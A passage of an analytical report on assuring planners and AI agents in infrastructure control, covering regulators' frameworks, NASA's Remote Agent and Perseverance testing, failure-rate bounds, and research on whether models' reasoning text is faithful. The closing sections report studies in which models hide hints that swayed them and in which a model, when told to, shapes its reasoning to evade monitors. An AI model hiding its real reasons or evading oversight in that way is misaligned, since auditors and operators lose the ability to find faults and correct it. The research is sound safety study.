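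NERC's main document on AI in control rooms, a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations, has a lower status than its standards. It can inform companies, but it cannot require more evidence from them than the standards do. The American Public Power Association, a trade body for community-owned utilities, has summarised the paper.

Grid companies mostly use machine learning to forecast and advise. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes decision-support systems that give the Texas grid operator's staff recommendations during critical moments. Utility Dive (2026) lists uses in forecasting load and weather, managing vegetation near power lines, and running programmes that adjust customers' demand. It also reports that New York's regulators identified a risk in utilities' "growing dependency" on AI during an audit. Language models are also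 beginning to reach the control room. Choi's *Control Room of the Future*, a presentation from a US national laboratory, shows a tool that helps operators interpret alarms using an AI model on the company's own computers.

In its training slides, Texas RE (2026), which monitors compliance with NERC's standards in Texas, contrasts machine learning with software that follows hard-coded instructions and describes AI as supporting human decisions. The important distinction, as in the cyber agencies' principles, is whether a system learned from data.

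That distinction leaves out one of the largest goal-directed systems in any industry. Grid operators have long used optimisation software that recalculates, typically every five minutes, how much each power station should generate to meet demand at the lowest cost without overloading the lines. As with the pump planner, nobody writes the schedule in advance, but engineers can read the costs and limits the software uses, and operators can override it. This is encouraging for planners with explicit goals, but it is weak evidence about AI agents, whose reasons for a choice are much harder to inspect.

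### Telecommunications: levels of autonomy and stated intent

Telecommunications companies distinguish most clearly between scripted automation and goal-directed systems, and many of them want to move from the first to the second. TM Forum, an association of network operators and suppliers, has a voluntary framework that rates networks from level 0, where people do the work with some help from monitoring tools, to level 5, full autonomy. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* quotes a description of the change as a move from "human-defined automation processes to true autonomous decision-making".

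At level 4, operators state an intent and the network works out how to achieve it. For example, an operator might ask for a delay below 50 milliseconds on video calls in one district. The software would choose which traffic to reroute and which radio settings to change, measure the delay, and adjust again if necessary. An intent is much like a goal in JPL's spacecraft software. TM Forum's description of level 4, quoted in Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today*, also includes prediction and continuous learning, so the software may be harder to check than a planner with a fixed model.

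An intent can also leave out an important constraint. If an operator asks a network to use as little energy as possible overnight, the network might switch off a mast that serves a hospital unless the intent also requires a minimum level of coverage.

Estimates of how far the industry has progressed differ:

- Heavy Reading's *Plotting a Course Toward Autonomous Operations* (2025) cites TM Forum's finding that most operators were at level 1 or 2.
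- ovr.news' *TM Forum Tracks Telco Network Autonomy* (2026), a summary of a trade press report, gives TM Forum's estimate for the industry as between 1.5 and 2.1.
- Fierce Network quotes a report that places most operators between levels 2 and 3.

All three are well below level 4, which 31 large operators and suppliers committed in 2023 to reach by 2025. Some individual tasks are further ahead. According to ovr.news, China Mobile has deployed autonomous fault management in regions with 660 million subscribers.

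A single rating for a whole network can mislead. Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026) points out that TM Forum applies level 4 only to "select scenarios", and that the rating describes a defined job within the network. An executive at Blue Planet, a software supplier, told Fierce Network that automating one function does not amount to level 4. Two companies that announce level 4 may therefore have achieved very different things.

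TM Forum created an evaluation tool partly to settle such questions. Bain's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* says the industry had lacked a common way to measure autonomy, and Fierce Network's *TM Forum launches first industry validation for autonomous network progress* describes a certification programme based on the tool. The certificate is evidence of how much the network does by itself. An assessor would need other evidence, such as tests of the network's limits and records of its decisions, to judge whether it operates safely.

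TM Forum's *IT with intent* describes trial projects whose participants concluded that AI was not yet mature enough to run complete control loops without human governance. The report is undated, and China Mobile's deployment suggests that this conclusion may no longer hold for fault management. It may still hold for broader intents, where success is harder to define.

### Nuclear power: limits around an unquantified component

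Nuclear regulators have given the clearest account of the difference between scripted automation and autonomy, although their industry has little AI in safety roles. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), published by the Canadian (CNSC), British (ONR) and American (NRC) regulators, defines automation as acting on a specific task according to predefined rules, as when a reactor's protection system starts because a measurement has passed its limit. Autonomy lets a system respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated.

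The regulators then classify AI by how independently it acts and how serious its failure would be:

| | AI assists people | AI acts with little or no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety or security** | Region 1 | Region 2 |
| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | Region 3, such as AI that helps to design a safety system | Region 4, such as AI that optimises control and protection |

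In region 3, people have time to check the AI's output before using it. In region 4 they may not have time, so either the AI must work properly or a more robust system must limit the damage if the AI fails. The pump planner would belong in region 4 if its failure could flood a road.

A system that seems to belong in a lower region can still affect safety. The regulators describe AI that recommends less maintenance on a power station's turbine. If this leads to more unnecessary turbine shutdowns, the reactor also has to shut down more often, which places extra demands on its safety systems. The planner that repeatedly fills the tank to the float switch also places extra demands on a safety system.

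Regulators require operators to demonstrate that they have adequately controlled the risks. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC state that their joint paper represents neither requirements nor guidance. The paper suggests starting with the standards that already apply and looking for gaps. For AI that helps control-room staff, an operator would consult the standards on control rooms and software, identify what they don't cover, and add safeguards.

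The largest gap is that, according to the regulators, no method exists to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail. This conflicts with standards such as IEC 61508, under which engineers calculate how reliable a safety function must be.

At the pumping station, SIL 2 was enough for the float switch only because engineers could assume that water would reach it no more than once in 11 years. They may be unable to justify that assumption for an AI controller. If they instead assume one such event a year, which they would also have to justify, the switch must reduce the risk of a flood by a factor of 2,000, and that requires SIL 3.

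The regulators therefore look to the design of the surrounding system for safety. Conventional equipment can restrict the AI's inputs and outputs, and if every permitted output is safe, safety depends much less on the AI. The regulators also favour the simplest suitable technology, because engineers can understand more of the ways it may fail. Where failure would be very serious, they expect operators to find it very hard to justify using AI.

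They do see cases where AI would reduce risk overall. A robot might handle hazardous material inside a glove box, a sealed container that workers normally reach into through gloves. If the chance of the robot damaging the box is negligible, the lower radiation dose to workers could justify using it. Banning AI regardless of how it is used would lose that benefit.

In 2024 nuclear regulators reported limited experience with AI in nuclear safety and security, but much research into possible uses. *Externally Focused*, a later page on the international work of the American regulator, the NRC, still describes the nuclear industry as exploring these technologies. The IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* is part of a technical report series, so it does not set binding requirements. The EU AI Act may not set them either, because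 the Commission's draft guidelines place AI safety components in nuclear energy production outside the Act's critical infrastructure category.

### The frameworks compared

| Framework | Status | What operators use | Evidence expected | Scripted and goal-directed control | Main views reflected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 principles, CISA and ASD's ACSC | Voluntary advice | Mostly predictive models near the equipment and language models in the office | Staged tests, monitoring, logs and a tested way to do without the AI | Main focus is on learned systems | Enforced boundary; records |
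| 2026 guidance on agents, ASD's ACSC | Voluntary advice | Agents, increasingly in critical infrastructure | Tests against attack, approved goals, combined logs and clear responsibility | Covers goal-directed agents built on language models | Boundary; whole system; explicit goals; records |
| EU AI Act | Binding law; infrastructure duties from 2 December 2027 | Varies by sector | Documentation, human oversight and logs for high-risk AI | Classifies AI by purpose and consequences, whether or not it is goal-directed | Records; boundary, through the treatment of backups |
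| NERC, electricity | Binding reliability standards; voluntary white paper on AI | Forecasts and advice, alongside long-established optimisation software | Certified operators and tested software changes | Same duties for both | Specification and testing |
| TM Forum, telecommunications | Voluntary industry framework | Mostly partial automation, with some autonomous fault management | Assessment of the level of autonomy | Explicitly different, with goal-directed control as the aim | Explicit goals |
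| CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, nuclear power | Binding duty to control risk; joint paper is neither requirement nor guidance | Mostly research, with little use in safety roles | A demonstration that the whole plant controls the risk if the AI fails | Explicitly different, with more scrutiny as autonomy and consequences increase | Whole system; boundary; specification |

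## Whether tests and proofs can cover behaviour nobody listed

Testers choose which situations to try, and engineers choose which properties to prove. A goal-directed system may later meet a situation nobody tested and respond with steps nobody has seen. Supporters of the strict view conclude that such a system should not perform a safety function. Others reply that good tests and proofs show how a system behaves in general, so nobody has to list every case.

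NASA has let onboard planners control several spacecraft, including Deep Space One in 1999 and the Perseverance rover since 2023. Engineers have documented the tests and the later faults for both.

### Goals for Deep Space One

Remote Agent was an experiment in running a spacecraft by goals instead of timed commands. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000) report in *Remote Agent Experiment* that its mission profile contained only two goals: to spend an hour a day working out the spacecraft's position, and to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours.

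A planner turned these goals into tasks. To work out its position, the spacecraft had to photograph asteroids, so the planner scheduled the photographs and any turns needed to point the camera. A second program, the executive, broke each task into commands and ran several tasks at once. A third program compared the commands with sensor readings to diagnose failures and suggest repairs. If a repair did not work, the executive put the spacecraft into a safe state and requested a new plan. Ground staff or the spacecraft's own fault protection could switch off the whole experiment with one command.

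### Testing outwards from the expected mission

In scenario testing, engineers run a system through a planned series of events and compare its responses with those they expect. Pecheur explains why this suits conventional spacecraft better than autonomous ones. On a conventional mission, experts on the ground choose the response to a surprise, so testers mainly need to check the individual command sequences. An autonomous controller contains responses to every possible combination of events, and tests can exercise only a small share of those responses.

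Remote Agent's team tested variations on the expected mission, changing the goals, the timing of faults and the responses of other software. Realistic test equipment was scarce, and one testbed allowed only ten tests in four weeks. The team therefore ran hundreds of variations on fast, simple simulators, and used the realistic equipment only for the expected mission and for checks on the spacecraft's safety.

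These tests found many faults, although the counts differ, probably because they cover different things. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* (Havelund, Lowry and colleagues) gives 100 to 200 bugs in 18 months. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues) gives more than 800 in six months. Bernard and colleagues count 580 problem reports over two years, some of which were requests for changes.

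Some faults escaped because of how the team chose its tests. For the planner, the team chose tests in which every pair of settings occurred together at least once. Ten settings with three values each have 59,049 combinations, but fewer than 20 tests can cover every pair. However, one planning failure depended on three settings together: the engine's start-up time, the wait until the next navigation period and the length of the turn to the first asteroid. The team had also assumed that turns took at most 20 minutes, when some took over an hour.

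A late change of goals exposed more problems. In March 1999 the mission's managers limited the engine to 12 hours of thrust and ruled out switching off the camera. The team compressed a six-day scenario into two days, which removed the slack between activities. The planner had to undo earlier choices more often and sometimes ran out of time before finding a plan.

The team had no time to repeat the full set of tests, so it concentrated on when the planner might have to start again, which could be at any of the 172,800 seconds in two days. It identified 25 start times at which the structure of the plan would change and ran 88 tests at, near or between them. The tests revealed two new bugs and suggested that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5 percent of possible start times, or roughly 14 minutes in the two days. Knowing the planner's structure made these few tests far more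 informative, provided that the team had found all the important points where the plan changed.

Fixing a bug also meant running new tests on the changed software. Bernard and colleagues report that a review board rejected 18 of 66 proposed changes, including six of the last ten. By then, avoiding a known fault was often safer than flying with a new fix.

### The deadlock in flight

Remote Agent took control at 11:04 Pacific time on 17 May 1999. About 20 hours later, engineers noticed that it had not turned off the ion engine as planned. The spacecraft was healthy, but Remote Agent's executive had stopped carrying out the plan. The engineers collected data and ended the run with about 70 percent of the experiment's objectives complete.

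The cause was a race condition, a fault that appears only when parallel tasks act in a particular order. Two tasks in the executive took turns, and each slept until the other signalled. Every signal also increased a counter. Before going to sleep, a task compared the counter with the value it had last seen, so that it would not miss a signal that had arrived while it was busy. With tasks A and B, the failure went like this:

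1. A checks the counter, finds no new signal and commits to going to sleep.
2. Before A is asleep, the computer switches to B.
3. B sends its signal. The counter goes up, but A is not yet asleep, so the signal wakes nothing.
4. B goes to sleep until A signals.
5. The computer switches back to A, which goes to sleep without checking the counter again.

Each task was now waiting for a signal that only the other could send, a condition called deadlock. The programmers had left out the usual remedy, a critical section, which prevents the computer from switching tasks between the check and the sleep.

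The fault could occur only if the computer switched tasks at exactly the wrong moment, and testers do not normally control that timing. Havelund and colleagues report that the fault had not appeared in over 300 hours of system-level testing. They add that the timing is highly sensitive to the operating environment, including which other tasks are running.

Remote Agent's plan correctly called for the engine to stop, so the deadlock did not come from a bad goal or a bad plan. A script with two parallel parts could have locked up in the same way. The deadlock is therefore evidence that parallel software is hard to test, and has little bearing on whether a planner can be trusted to choose well. The planner's own weakness, which the 88 tests had measured, was that it might not find a plan in time.

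The engineers wrote a correction overnight, but the mission's managers declined to send it because it had not been tested enough. They judged the deadlock very unlikely to recur in a six-hour run. That Friday, Remote Agent ran with the fault uncorrected and completed the remaining objectives. A lost message left it with a wrong estimate of the engine's state, but the error turned out to be harmless.

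### The same error two years earlier

In the spring of 1997, Havelund and colleagues had used a model checker called SPIN on another part of the executive. They found five errors, and the developers acknowledged that testing would not have found them. In one of these errors, as in the later fault, a task checked for new events and then went to sleep, with a gap between the two steps.

SPIN took no more than about 20 seconds to check each model, but preparing the model took about 12 person-weeks because the researchers had to reduce some 3,000 lines of code to 500 by hand. The code that failed in flight was written after the 1997 check had ended, and nobody repeated the check on it.

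After the failure, the same research group tried to find the fault without help from the engineers who had already diagnosed it. They received the code on a Friday and by Sunday morning had a model that deadlocked. They already knew that the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive, and some of them recognised the pattern from 1997. Their result shows how quickly a model checker can confirm a suspicion. The 1997 work is more relevant to unknown faults, because the researchers had no failure to explain at the time.

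Model checking can cover sequences of events that nobody listed, but it cannot supply a missing requirement. For Remote Agent, nobody had to imagine the unlucky switch between tasks, because SPIN tried every order of events in its model. People still had to choose which code to model and which properties to check. Deadlock is an easy property to choose, since almost no program should stop forever. "Keep enough water for a large fire" is harder, because somebody must first think that such a fire could happen.

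### A simple planner for Perseverance

Until October 2023, Mars rovers followed a master sequence, a script that fixed when the rover woke, warmed its motors, carried out each activity and slept. Operators could not predict how long activities would take, so they left wide margins. *In OBP We Trust*, by Parjan and Gaines, cites a study of an earlier rover, Curiosity, whose activities took an average of 28 percent less time than planned.

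On 5 October 2023, Perseverance began routine operation with its On Board Planner. Operators now send a set of activities with priorities, permitted times and dependencies, such as taking photographs only after a drive has finished. The planner schedules these activities, along with sleep and equipment heating. If an activity ends early or runs late, the planner can move the next one or produce a new schedule. This is a limited form of goal-directed control, because people still choose the activities.

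The scheduling method is deliberately simple. The planner considers activities in order of priority, finds a suitable time for each and never reconsiders that choice. Suppose an hour of photography can start at ten or eleven, and a less important one-hour measurement must start at ten. If the planner puts the photography at ten, it cannot fit in the measurement, although starting the photography at eleven would leave room for both.

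JPL chose a simple planner that misses some opportunities because the rover's processor is slow and runs about 90 tasks. The planner's simplicity also made it easier to assure. Chien (2025) reports in *Trusted AI on Mars* that engineers proved the scheduler always finishes by showing that every part of its calculation has a limit. They also rejected a feature that would have adjusted the planner to its expected running time, because the gain did not justify the extra complexity and testing. Remote Agent's more flexible planner, by contrast, could search until its time ran out.

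The planner's actions are also restricted. According to *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025), it starts the same kind of command sequences that operators used before and cannot change the rover's communication periods. The fault monitors that protect the rover from human mistakes also protect it from mistakes the planner makes.

### From 154 requirements to two years on Mars

The testers checked 154 requirements through 32 verification activities, each a group of related tests. In one test, activity C could run only if A had succeeded and B had finished. Activities D and E could run once C had finished, or if the planner had left C out. The tester forced A to fail. The planner correctly dropped C and still ran D and E, so A's failure did not stop the rest of the day's work.

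Parjan and Gaines report that the campaign found and resolved 57 anomalies. Several critical ones concerned heating, where the planner had to work with a complicated set of other software. For some anomalies, the team gave operators a rule to follow instead of changing the code. Reich and Chien's later presentation, *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (2025), gives somewhat different totals of 182 test cases in 35 activities and 59 problem reports.

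Reich and Chien judged that scenario testing, the main method for two earlier satellites with onboard planners, was not enough for Perseverance because the rover is more complex and its surroundings and activities are harder to predict. The testers therefore concentrated on individual capabilities, such as managing the battery or waking the rover, and used scenarios as secondary evidence. They had an unusually good supply of scenarios because Perseverance had already operated for about 500 Martian days under the old method. They converted plans the rover had carried out into plans for the new software.

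Because of this record, the team also dropped formal Monte Carlo testing, which runs many cases with randomly varied conditions. Reich and Chien note that such tests would have been critical if the planner had been in use at landing. A water company installing a planner at an established station could copy JPL's approach by replaying old demand records, but the owner of a new station has no such records.

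Before the full change, JPL tried basic functions on Mars three times between May and July 2023, then held a rehearsal on a nearly identical rover on Earth. Gaines still counted five flight anomalies in the first year that involved flaws in the planner. The rover missed an activity in two of them. In one, the planner contributed to a failure to schedule the activity, and in the other it rejected a plan that operators had activated in an unusual way. None of the five stopped operators from using the planner in the next planning cycle.

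By 25 September 2025, the planner had carried out 384 plans over 656 Martian days, with 10,688 rounds of scheduling. Chien reports that the rover had returned to master sequences only for solar conjunction, when the Sun comes between Earth and Mars. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports over 400 plans and 700 Martian days by December 2025, with an average of 16 schedule revisions a day.

Nobody reviewed those 10,688 results in advance, and the known failures were minor. This is evidence against the claim that people must review every schedule before a planner can be useful and dependable. The record does not show whether such a planner could serve as a safety function, because the rover never depended on the planner alone. All these reports also come from the laboratory that built the planner.

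### The 3/n bound

A calculation shows how much we can conclude from a run without failures. Let p be the probability that a system fails on one demand, an occasion when it has to work. If n demands are independent and equally likely to cause a failure, the probability of no failures is (1 − p)^n.

The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

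(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 demands without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 percent. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests alone cannot rule out 1 percent. For continuous operation, the upper bound after T hours without a failure is 3/T failures an hour. The earlier figure of 30 million hours for a rate of one failure in ten million hours comes from this rule.

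| Target | Evidence needed without a failure | Time for one installation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 100 demands | 300 demands | 10 months at one demand a night |
| 1 failure in 1,000 demands | 3,000 demands | About 8 years at one demand a night |
| 1 failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | About 342,000 years |

A determined test team can verify a target of 1 in 1,000, but verifying one in a billion per hour, the strictest end of SIL 4, would take 342 years even with a thousand identical installations. A single failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, which lengthens the test. If engineers then correct the software, the count strictly speaking starts again, because they have a new version.

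Remote Agent's 300 hours of testing could not rule out a deadlock rate as high as 1 percent an hour, which would give an 18 percent chance of a deadlock in the first 20 hours of flight. Bernard and colleagues report that the two tasks had raced thousands of times on the ground without locking up, but this was evidence about the flight only if timing on the spacecraft resembled timing on the ground.

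The answer also depends on what counts as a demand. Suppose a failure of Perseverance's planner means an anomaly that forces a return to master sequences. There were none in 10,688 rounds of scheduling, so if each round counts as a demand, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 3,600. But rounds on the same day share a plan, weather and battery, so they are not independent. If each of the 384 plans counts as one demand instead, the bound rises to 1 in 128.

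Simulation can supply more test hours. JPL's software testbed runs six times faster than real time, and at that speed 10,000 computers could simulate 3 billion hours in less than six years. But the result would apply only to the simulated world. If the simulator left out a pipe that two pumps share, no number of simulated hours would reveal the lower flow. Engineers would need evidence that the simulator was almost never wrong in a way that mattered, which is about as hard to test as the original claim.

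A proof removes the need for billions of hours of testing if it covers every state that matters. Engineers then have to check the model and its assumptions instead of measuring how often rare failures occur. At the pumping station, they could prove that the monitor always orders the pumps to stop in time, but they would still have to estimate how often the level sensor or valve fails. They can estimate a valve's failure rate much more easily than an AI agent's, because they have records of similar valves.

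### New goals, models and surroundings

The 3/n bound applies to future demands that resemble the tested ones. Suppose the pump controller completes 3,000 test nights without a failure, so its upper bound is 0.1 percent a night. Now suppose that on a fraction f of future nights something happens that the tests never included, such as fire crews opening hydrants. The tests give no information about those nights, so in the worst case the controller fails on all of them. The upper bound becomes:

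(1 − f) × 3/n + f

If f is 1 percent, or about four nights a year, the bound rises from 0.1 to 1.1 percent. Another 30,000 ordinary nights would barely reduce it, but a few dozen tests with open hydrants could reduce it greatly.

A new goal can also lead a system into untested behaviour, even when its surroundings stay the same. When Remote Agent's managers shortened its mission, the planner had to produce tightly packed schedules that earlier tests had barely covered. Changing a planner's model of the world can also lead it to choose schedules it would previously have rejected. Tests of the old version are still useful to the extent that engineers can show which behaviour has stayed the same.

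Engineers can limit this problem by switching off untested features, as JPL did with the Perseverance rover's driving software. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new version was ready before engineers had finished testing it, because the test rover on Earth had lost some of its wheel motors to another project. JPL sent the software to Mars in August 2025 with the untested new features switched off. Before the update, engineers had to test only the changes they could not disable.

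The owner of an AI agent usually has no such option. When a supplier replaces the underlying language model, the change may affect every decision, and there is no list of new features to switch off. Unless the owner can show that the old results still apply, 3,000 successful tests of the previous model provide little evidence about the new one.

### When the same test gives different results

If a planner always produces the same schedule from the same inputs, repeating a test adds nothing. But an AI agent can act differently when given identical instructions, according to the agencies' 2026 guidance, so one success may be luck.

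Suppose an agent responds correctly to a burst main in 90 percent of runs. A single test will probably miss the fault, and the agent has a 35 percent chance of passing ten tests in a row. Thirty straight passes would lower the upper bound on its failure rate in that situation to about 10 percent, which is still high for a town's water supply.

A tester limited to 300 runs must choose between trying 300 situations once each and trying ten situations 30 times each. Trying more situations is better for finding those that always cause a failure, while repeating them is better for finding failures that happen only sometimes. A sensible compromise is to try many situations once, then repeat those in which a failure would do the most harm.

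Testers should also report the results for each situation, because an average can hide failures concentrated in one of them. An agent that fails in 1 percent of runs may fail occasionally in every situation, or it may fail every time a main bursts and never otherwise. The second kind of agent is more dangerous during a burst, but its fault is easier to reproduce and correct.

A system can still be usable when its output varies. In 2025, a program that works out Perseverance's position gave slightly different answers from identical data. Engineers traced this to at least 46 unreliable bits in the memory of a commercial processor. They stopped the program from using the affected memory and had the rover run the calculation more than once. The rover accepts a position only if two answers agree, normally to within 10 centimetres. Maimone and colleagues report that in February 2026 one attempt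 failed a memory check and the next two produced identical, valid results.

This remedy works because the rover has one true position. Two different pump schedules may both be acceptable, and an agent may propose the same bad schedule twice, so it is more useful to check each proposed plan against explicit limits. NASA JPL describes a similar check, done in simulation, for Claude's two Mars drives. Engineers could check the actual route, so they did not have to establish how the language model would behave on every route. There is much less time for such a check when an agent must respond within seconds.

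### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Testing alone cannot show that a system fails only once in a billion hours, because the tests would take too long. Such a claim also needs a proof, a simple backup with a known failure rate, or both. Testing is feasible for a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000, but people disagree about whether results from listed situations can predict behaviour in unlisted ones.

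Blind trials would directly test the view that every behaviour needs its own specification. Developers would freeze a planner and predict its failure rate. Outsiders would then write several thousand new demands, including changed goals and unusual conditions, without knowing which cases the developers had tested. If several planners met their predictions, that view would be hard to defend at this level of reliability. If failures were concentrated in the new kinds of demand, it would have much better support than it has now.

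Outsiders could compare tests with proofs by planting faults in a system's goal, its model of the world and its code, then asking separate teams to find them without hints. The team that model-checked Remote Agent would probably be good at finding timing errors in the code. It is less certain that they would notice a fire reserve set at 6 percent instead of 60, because that depends on the requirements they are given.

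Operators could publish the number of demands alongside every anomaly and state whether it arose within the conditions they had tested. A cluster of anomalies within those conditions would suggest too few tests or an error in a proof, while a cluster outside them would suggest that the conditions were poorly chosen. For AI agents, the most useful experiment would be to repeat the same blind trial, with many runs of each situation, every time a supplier changes the model. If the failure rate for each situation stayed stable through several changes, owners would have some reason to rely on earlier tests. Otherwise, each new model would need its own full set of tests.

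## Whether a recorded rationale shows why the system acted

When an AI agent fails a trial, or starts a pump it should have left off, investigators look for the reason in its decision record. Researchers call a rationale faithful if it reflects what caused the action. An unfaithful rationale can still be clear and sensible. If it wrongly blames a sensor, an auditor who believes it may replace a working sensor and leave the real fault in place.

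### Traces, reasoning text and later explanations

In the pump planner's decision record described earlier, running one pump was cheapest at £38.60 and running both came next at £39.10. The listed costs are a trace, which the program saves as it makes the choice. To check that these costs determined the choice, an auditor can add £1 to the cost of running one pump and rerun the planner, which should then choose to run both. If it doesn't, the code that writes the log does not correctly reflect how the planner chooses.

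A large language model has no such list of costs. Before it acts, it writes reasoning text, which researchers call a chain of thought. Each word becomes part of the input for the next, so the text can influence the action. But the model performs a vast number of calculations for every word, and the text may omit factors that influenced those calculations.

The model can also write an explanation after acting, for example when an operator asks why it started a pump. That explanation cannot have influenced the action, because the pump was already running when the model wrote it.

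| Rationale | What an auditor can establish from it | What the auditor must establish in other ways |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's trace | Which options the planner compared, which limits ruled some out, and why one won | Whether the readings, the tank model and the goal were right |
| Reasoning text written before the action | Which facts and intentions the model wrote down before it acted | Whether those facts were true, and whether they caused the action |
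| Explanation written afterwards | What the operator was told | What caused the action |

Some designs combine a language model with a trace. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) describes earlier research in which a model translated a question into a short program, and running the program produced the answer. The program faithfully shows how the answer followed from the translation, but not why the model translated the question that way. Young adds that the method does not extend to open-ended problems that nobody can put into symbols. An agent with explicit beliefs and plans can produce a similar trace for the choices its rules cover.

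### Planting a hint in the question

Researchers cannot simply look up the cause of a model's answer, so they create a cause themselves and see whether the model mentions it. The usual test has four steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. Researchers ask again with a hint towards one wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C.
3. If the model switches to C, they conclude that the hint influenced it.
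4. They check whether its reasoning text mentions the hint.

Much of this research builds on a 2025 Anthropic study. Its main finding, as Young reports it, was that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Models that had learned in training to use hints more, because doing so earned reward, mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time.

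Young then tested 12 models whose weights anyone can download. The models answered 498 questions with six kinds of hint, and the hints changed their answers in 10,276 cases. They mentioned the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases, though the rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across models. The rate also varied by hint, from 79.4 percent when the hint claimed to come from a stolen answer key to 35.5 percent when it claimed the model had given the same answer before. An auditor should therefore be wary of any single figure for an agent's honesty, because an agent might reliably mention an improper instruction but never mention that it was repeating the previous night's pump settings.

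The overall rate also depends on how it is scored. A second automated classifier put it at 82.6 percent instead of 69.7. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's study, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and that the supplier may have updated the model.

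These tests also show why auditors need the reasoning text as well as the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint changed a model's answer. The model mentioned the hint only in its reasoning text in 55.4 percent of cases, only in its answer in 0.5 percent, and in neither in 11.8 percent. A water company that receives only the agent's final messages would miss most of these mentions, so the access it negotiates should include the full reasoning text. However, the models were answering multiple-choice questions, and they might mention hints in their answers more often if an auditor asked directly for their reasons.

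### Tasks that need written working

A model can follow the clue "the professor says C" without any working, so it has little need to mention it. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by the non-profit AI evaluator METR, tested whether harder clues would leave more evidence in a model's written reasoning. METR gave models maths problems they could not solve unaided, along with clues to the answers. Some clues took several steps to decipher, such as a sum hidden in a note about a software change.

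METR examined 21,272 runs in which the models could not use the clue without writing out their reasoning. It found only three in which a model plausibly failed both to show its main steps and to mention the clue. This is strong evidence that reasoning text is informative when a model depends on it. However, METR's standard was looser than Anthropic's, since a model that wrote out the arithmetic would pass even if it claimed to have seen the sum in a dream. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often.

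In a different experiment, Jia and Mu (2026, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*) changed the reasoning text itself. They took correct chains of reasoning, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. If the model still reached the right answer, the corrupted step had not determined the outcome. With Google's small model Gemma-2-9B, the corrupted step led to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of cases on school maths, 22.3 percent on general knowledge and 40.9 percent on hard reasoning problems. The written steps affected the answer more on harder tasks, but even there the model recovered from the error or ignored it in most cases. The study covered only small models, with up to nine billion parameters.

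*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that models' reasoning was more monitorable on easier tasks, meaning that an observer could better predict something about a model's behaviour from what it wrote. This finding and the previous one seem to conflict, but they can both be true, because on a hard problem the text may influence the model more strongly and yet be harder for an observer to follow.

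Most pump decisions are easy. An agent that reads a water level of 81 percent can leave the pumps off without writing out its reasoning, so any reasoning it does write may have little to do with the choice. Written reasoning is more likely to affect the choice when a main bursts and the agent has to weigh the fire reserve against the water escaping from the burst main.

### Newer models need to write less

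METR's result depends on models needing to write out their reasoning, which they now need to do less. In December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published results on how hard a maths problem models can solve without written working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only six-minute problems. If models can do the same in engineering, an agent could plan a response to a burst main without writing down any steps.

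Models have also become better at controlling their reasoning text. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated their difficulty with this as reassuring. That reassurance was out of date by September. Forkast reports that OpenAI's measure of this control rose from 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

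OpenAI cautions that the findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. The results therefore do not show that Astra's ordinary reasoning is deceptive, but they rule out trusting it on the grounds that a model could not shape its reasoning text even if it tried.

Part of the change may come from the model's design. Forkast describes Astra as using recurrent depth, in which a model passes its internal results through the same layers repeatedly before it writes. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this kind of design in the Ouro family of models. With more loops, the reasoning text became less informative on three of eight tasks and stayed about as informative on the other five.

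In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had anticipated.

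Training may reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes rewarding models for reasoning text that is informative about their output. This improved monitorability in three test models whose reasoning had become less informative, and it made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer in models that researchers had not degraded. An auditor would still need to test whether the reasoning caused the action, because text can predict an action accurately without causing it.

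### Why a replay may give a different answer

An auditor who doubts a rationale can replay the decision, but an AI agent may then act differently. One reason is that language models usually pick each token (a word or part of a word) at random, according to the probabilities they calculate for every candidate. Engineers can remove this source of variation by always taking the most probable token or by fixing the random seed. The same prompt, settings and seed can still produce different text, as *CoRun* (2026) explains.

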